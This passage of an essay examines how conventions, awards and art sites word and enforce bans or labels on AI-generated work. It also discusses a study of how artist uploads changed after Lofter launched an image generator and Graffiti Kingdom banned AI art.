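| Comic-Con art show | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned if it generates any of the drawing |
| UK Games Expo | Depends on what counts as "significant" | Probably allowed | Allowed if a person does the central creative work |
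| Bandcamp | Depends on what counts as "substantial" | Probably allowed | Probably allowed if it changes little |
| Newgrounds | Allowed if noted | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Cara portfolios | Probably banned | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Nebula Awards, December 2025 rules | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Under Comic-Con's wording, organisers don't have to argue about whether a generated background is significant, but a drawing with one generated cloud is excluded. UK Games Expo's wording would allow that drawing, but exhibitors have to guess how much generated content is allowed.

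Whether artists can use generated images as references depends on whether a rule covers the finished work or the process behind it. Comic-Con's rule covers the material on display, and a drawing based on a generated pose contains no generated material. The Nebula rule covers the author's whole process, which readers can't see in the finished story, so SFWA has to rely on what authors admit. Fur Affinity's policy falls in between. According to *Online Appendix A Platform AI Policies*, the site also bans works derived from generated content, which would cover a tracing and perhaps a close copy.

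UK Games Expo's accessibility clause, much like the fundamental-alteration test, allows the aid but protects the central activity. It would probably let the artist with a tremor sell prints there but exclude the pictures that Midjourney rendered for Sean Aaberg. Comic-Con's rule has no such clause, so either artist would have to ask the coordinator, whom the rule makes "the sole judge of acceptability".

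Small differences in wording can also produce odd results. The print marketplace INPRNT bans only works generated "completely" by an automated process, so a seller could argue that one hand-painted correction makes a picture acceptable. MCM Comic Con, a British convention, bans pictures "primarily created" with image generators, but bans comics whose illustrations "were produced using AI tools". It could therefore accept a poster with a generated background but reject a comic with the same background.

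The reasons behind a ban affect how long it is likely to last. Revoy quotes Cara's position that it won't host AI portfolios "unless the rampant ethical and data privacy issues around datasets are resolved". A model trained with artists' consent could meet that condition, but it wouldn't satisfy Newgrounds, whose guidelines, as quoted in AlternativeTo's *Anti-AI Art Communities*, also bar fractal generators. These programs draw patterns from mathematical formulas and don't need anyone's pictures, so Newgrounds must be objecting to something other than unlicensed training.

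### Comic-Con's change of rule

From at least 2024 until January 2026, Comic-Con allowed AI-generated pictures in its art show but barred their sale. Exhibitors had to label the pictures as AI-produced and disclose any prompt asking for something like "done in the style of" another artist. Bleeding Cool (2026) noted that the policy's wording had been the same for the two previous shows and that "no one seemed to care".

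Tiana Oreglia, a comic and concept artist, was one of the first to notice the AI rule for San Diego Comic-Con's art show in 2026. She told her friends and wrote to the convention. Karla Ortiz heard about the rule from fellow artists and criticised it to her large following on Bluesky. The convention replaced the rule with a full ban less than 24 hours after the protest began, according to Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026).

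Ortiz objected to the show giving "valuable space" to generated pictures beside the work of artists who had struggled to get there. She told 404 Media that artists were already losing work to AI. Studios used to hire them for long projects that included storyboards and early designs, she said, but some now generate those stages and ask the artist only to paint the result. She thought Comic-Con was telling artists they were replaceable when it displayed work from models trained on their pictures. Oreglia called the old rule a slippery slope towards treating AI as normal, at an institution "built off the backs of artists".

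Comic-Con's old rule had already dealt with deception and sales, but a labelled picture that nobody could buy still took up wall space and had the convention's approval. Ortiz and Oreglia cared about both the space and the approval, so a clearer label wouldn't have satisfied them. The comics artist Tyler Crook, quoted by Comics Beat, said he would never submit work to a show that displayed AI images next to his. Another critic, Ethan Sacks, predicted that Comic-Con would reverse course if enough writers and artists threatened to pull out. Such threats are credible because an art show depends on artists to submit work.

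Comic-Con issued no official explanation, according to Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show*, so its reasons are known only second-hand. Glen Wooten, an organiser of the art show, told Oreglia that the no-sale condition was a deterrent, dating from when AI was just starting to appear. He seemed to her to be strongly against generative AI but unable to change the policy until the protest put pressure on the convention's office. A commenter at Comics Beat reported a similar email from Wooten. If this is right, the old rule was meant to keep generated work out without banning it. Artists who read it as a welcome misunderstood its purpose, though reasonably, since it said that such work "may be placed in the show".

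The new ban applies only to the art show, which Comics Beat calls one of the oldest but least publicised parts of the convention. In 2025, Forbes found that Comic-Con was unusual in having no documented AI policy for its exhibit floor. Other conventions are stricter about their sales areas. At Dragon Con in September 2025, organisers had police escort out a vendor who was selling AI prints. Even so, Oreglia has seen more AI art at conventions recently, including in the dealers' hall of a San Francisco event.

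### Rules that reach ordinary software

UK Games Expo had no public rule on AI at its June 2026 show, although several creators had asked for one. Some exhibitors showed games containing generated material without disclosing it. Wargamer's *Tabletop creators push back against AI at UK Games Expo 2026* (2026) describes buying a role-playing book from a small Belgian team at the show, then worrying at home about not having asked whether the team had used AI.

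The organisers of UK Games Expo published their ban on AI-generated work on September 24. Chan (2026), in *UK Games Expo bans AI-generated work via a new policy*, asked them how they would identify generated material and got no immediate reply. Chan pointed out that if exhibitors have to prove their products are human-made, the work will fall on small teams that already spend a lot of money and time to attend.

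About three weeks later the organisers apologised for using AI themselves. A member of their content team had made a social media graphic for an exhibitor, Killer Board Games, in a design program. One of the filters used contained an AI tool, which the designer hadn't intended to use. Girdwood (2026), in *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post*, reports that artists and attendees spotted the generated elements and complained.

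The graphic may not have broken the written rule, which covers what exhibitors display and sell and permits minor editing. Nobody outside the team can say whether AI made a "significant part" of the image without knowing how much the filter changed. The organisers still promised to avoid that filter "and anything of that nature". Many people evidently expected a stricter standard than the one in the policy, and the organisers accepted it. An exhibitor who reads only the policy might use the same filter and face the same complaints.

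The official penalties are fairly mild. Under the published text, the organisers first require exhibitors to remove the product and may close the stand if they refuse, although Girdwood writes that exhibitors risk immediate closure. The published process lets exhibitors correct an honest mistake, though withdrawing its only game could still ruin a small publisher's weekend. MCM Comic Con avoids part of the problem by naming "image upscalers" and "basic photo filters" as acceptable tools.

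SFWA had more trouble with its wording. Its rules first excluded only works written entirely by a language model. Authors who had used one in any other way could compete if they disclosed it, and the disclosure would appear on the final ballot. The board defended this approach in *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025), which it published on December 19 and replaced later that day. After two votes, the board extended the ban to partly generated works, and disclosing the use of a model would now disqualify a work instead of adding a note to the ballot.

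Three days later the board apologised. It wrote that in trying to inform voters about the many ways language models now influence writing, "we actually made things worse". It also asked members and other readers in a survey how they saw the technology being used.

In *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards*, Bernoff objected that the phrase "at any point during the writing process" is hard to apply when Google Search, Microsoft Word and Grammarly all contain AI. A novelist who searches for the boiling point of mercury may get an answer written by a language model. Read literally, the December rule would disqualify that writer's novel. SFWA surely didn't want that, but a careful author can't tell which uses it meant to overlook.

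The amended rule also gives authors a reason to keep quiet about using AI. An author who admits that a chatbot suggested the name of a village loses the nomination, but would probably keep it by saying nothing. Under the original rule, the same author could have admitted this and still won.

SFWA has since worked more slowly. Its *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) describes a working group of staff, the awards rules committee and the Nebula commissioner, which used the survey answers in its discussions. SFWA now publishes guidance with examples, and nomination decisions go through a process that includes appeals. Examples and appeals are probably more useful than another attempt to word the rule perfectly, because software will keep changing after the organisers write it.

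Bandcamp asks users to report music that seems to rely heavily on AI and reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated", as Blunt Magazine reports. This gives it wide discretion in doubtful cases. Suspicion is a low standard, given how often people mistake human work for AI.

### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

Protests show what the most vocal artists think of a rule. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Huang, Fu and Ghose, 2026) examines how artists respond more generally by comparing two Chinese art sites that took opposite positions on generative AI within two weeks of each other.

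Graffiti Kingdom, a site for original illustration, banned AI-generated art on February 22, 2023. It said it would review existing pictures and punish violations, though staff later explained that offenders would keep their accounts and other work.

Lofter, a much broader creative site, opened its image generator on March 6. It described the tool as a way to make profile pictures and said it hadn't trained the tool on members' work. RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter’s A.I. Art Generator* reported complaints that the tool disregarded creators' rights. On March 7 Lofter promised to block downloads and publication of the generated images. It took the generator offline the next day and apologised on March 10 and March 16.

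The researchers collected the full posting histories of artists who used Lofter's "painting" tag between 2020 and 2023. For Graffiti Kingdom, they went through about 40,000 pages of daily uploads and gathered nearly everything posted from 2019 onward.

A policy that applies to a whole site leaves no unaffected members to compare with, so Huang and colleagues compared artists at the same stage of membership. For people who joined Lofter 12 months before the launch, the 13th to 15th months of membership came after it. People who joined 15 to 19 months before the launch had already completed those months, so their uploads show how much artists normally post at that stage. The researchers left out comparisons in which the earlier group's posting helped predict the later group's, since the two groups might have influenced each other. The main analysis covered 140,061 artists on Lofter and 24,178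 on Graffiti Kingdom.

This method compares the spring of 2023 with earlier months, so something other than Lofter's launch, such as a burst of news about AI, could have discouraged artists at the same time. But activity rose on Graffiti Kingdom during almost the same weeks, so a general loss of enthusiasm among Chinese artists can't easily explain both results. The effects also went in the same direction when the researchers compared each artist's uploads with that artist's uploads a year earlier.

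### How much artists' activity changed

Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) reports the study's best-known figure, a fall of more than 15% in uploads on Lofter. This probably understates the loss of pictures. The main analysis uses the logarithm of uploads plus one, because most artists post nothing in most months and zero has no logarithm. When an artist goes from one upload to none, their output falls by 100%, but uploads plus one falls from two to one, a drop of only 50%.

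The online appendix also reports a Poisson regression, which can handle zeros directly. The table gives its estimates as percentage changes in uploads. It also shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of artists who posted anything.

| Month after the policy | Lofter: uploads | Lofter: artists posting | Graffiti Kingdom: uploads | Graffiti Kingdom: artists posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
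| First | −23% | −2.8 | +19% | +1.6 |
| Second | −45% | −6.5 | +13% | +1.4 |
| Third | −44% | −6.6 | −7% | +0.9 |

On Lofter, about six or seven fewer artists in every hundred posted anything in the second and third months. Prolific artists count for more in the upload figures, but removing the top 1% of artists from the main analysis hardly changed the estimates.

The drop in artists' posting on Lofter lasted much longer than the platform's AI generator did. It was still present in the sixth and final month of one analysis, although the estimated effect had shrunk somewhat from its peak.

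It's less clear how long the ban helped Graffiti Kingdom. The Marketing Science Institute's February 2026 summary says the boost lasted about two months. This fits the table, where the 7% fall in the third month is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. But the six-month analysis, which uses different comparison groups, finds a small gain in every month. Comparing artists' uploads with their own a year earlier shows a gain that grows over time, while testing for a sudden jump at the date of the ban shows a small one that soon fades. The early rise appears with every method, but the results differ on whether it lasts into the summer.

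The gain is also modest compared with Lofter's loss. A site's managers could reasonably conclude that avoiding an unpopular generator matters more than announcing a ban. The study doesn't show whether a ban is better than a compulsory label, because neither site switched between those two rules, and Lofter's decision wasn't about which pictures members could submit.

### Which artists reacted, and to what

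On Lofter, the artists who cut their activity the most were those who were popular, also posted on other sites, or disliked AI. Losing popular artists especially hurts a gallery because they attract viewers who may then discover other members. Artists with accounts elsewhere could switch most easily, and some may have posted there instead.

Huang and colleagues argue that artists took a launch or a ban as a signal of whether the site would value their work in future, and decided how much to invest in it on that basis. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* quotes the researchers saying that such choices signal to people "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued".

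To test this, the team used a language model to classify Lofter posts about AI and had 11 art students check samples of the results. Its labels matched the students' majority view on 92% of posts for attitude and 81% for the reason for disliking AI. The main reasons were fear of replacement, low quality and copyright infringement. According to the Marketing Science Institute, only 7% of the complaints focused on the tool itself.

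That 7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who wrote "AI art is theft" the day after the launch could well have been angry about the generator without naming it. Artists may also have complained about copyright for the more practical reason that they feared Lofter would train a model on their uploads and didn't believe its denials. Lin found signs of the same concern on DeviantArt.

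The long decline on Lofter is more persuasive. If artists had mainly disliked having the tool on the site, they should have returned once it was gone, especially after two apologies. They may have stayed away because they no longer trusted the company, or because they had settled in elsewhere during the protest. If they had settled in elsewhere, the signal still mattered at the start but doesn't explain why the effect lasted.

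Uploads to Graffiti Kingdom rose even though the ban removed some work people would otherwise have posted. Artists therefore had some reason to post more. They may have taken the ban as a sign of respect or expected less competition. Huang and colleagues count expectations about competition as part of the signal, so their study doesn't separate these two motives. The difference matters to a site that can't enforce its ban, because artists who came for less competition will leave when they notice the generated pictures.

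### People the upload counts miss

These figures don't measure how many people the bans kept out. Suppose a site has 100 artists who each post two pictures a month, and five of them can't make pictures without a generator. If the site bans generated work, those five leave, and the other 95 post 20% more, uploads rise from 200 to 228 a month. The ban looks like a success even though it excluded five artists. Anyone the ban deterred from joining later never appears in the data.

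Graffiti Kingdom's results support the claim that a ban can encourage artists who draw. They can't show whether that encouragement is worth the exclusion, because they don't cover the people who left or stayed away. This is a serious gap, since the exclusion argument is about those people. A study would have to find and interview them to learn what they lost.

Bans achieve some things that labels can't. Comic-Con's art show now reserves its limited wall space for human artists, as Ortiz wanted. A buyer at the next UK Games Expo can reasonably treat an exhibitor's presence as a promise that people made the product, and can blame the exhibitor if that promise is false. How far a buyer should rely on the promise depends on enforcement, and nobody has yet measured how much generated work these bans keep out.

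Newgrounds has an advantage because it backs its written rule with a scouting system, which hides new artists' pictures by default until an established member vouches for the artist. This makes it harder to flood the gallery with generated pictures from new accounts. It also means a beginner with no contacts has to wait to be noticed, much as they would have before image generators existed.

Bans mainly burden people who have little say in the rules. Small publishers have to find out what every filter in their software does. Artists whose styles resemble generated work have to answer more accusations, and people who rely on AI because of a disability may have to ask a stranger for an exception.

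The organisations that write the bans have mostly listened to working artists and writers. SFWA's board voted twice in one day and asked for wider comments only after it changed the rule. Comic-Con acted after artists protested, and UK Games Expo acted after creators campaigned for a ban. They have good reason to listen, because they depend on the people who complained. But a convention that hears only from artists who can threaten to withdraw their work won't hear from someone like Aaberg, whose labelled picture it could refuse without losing anything it needs.
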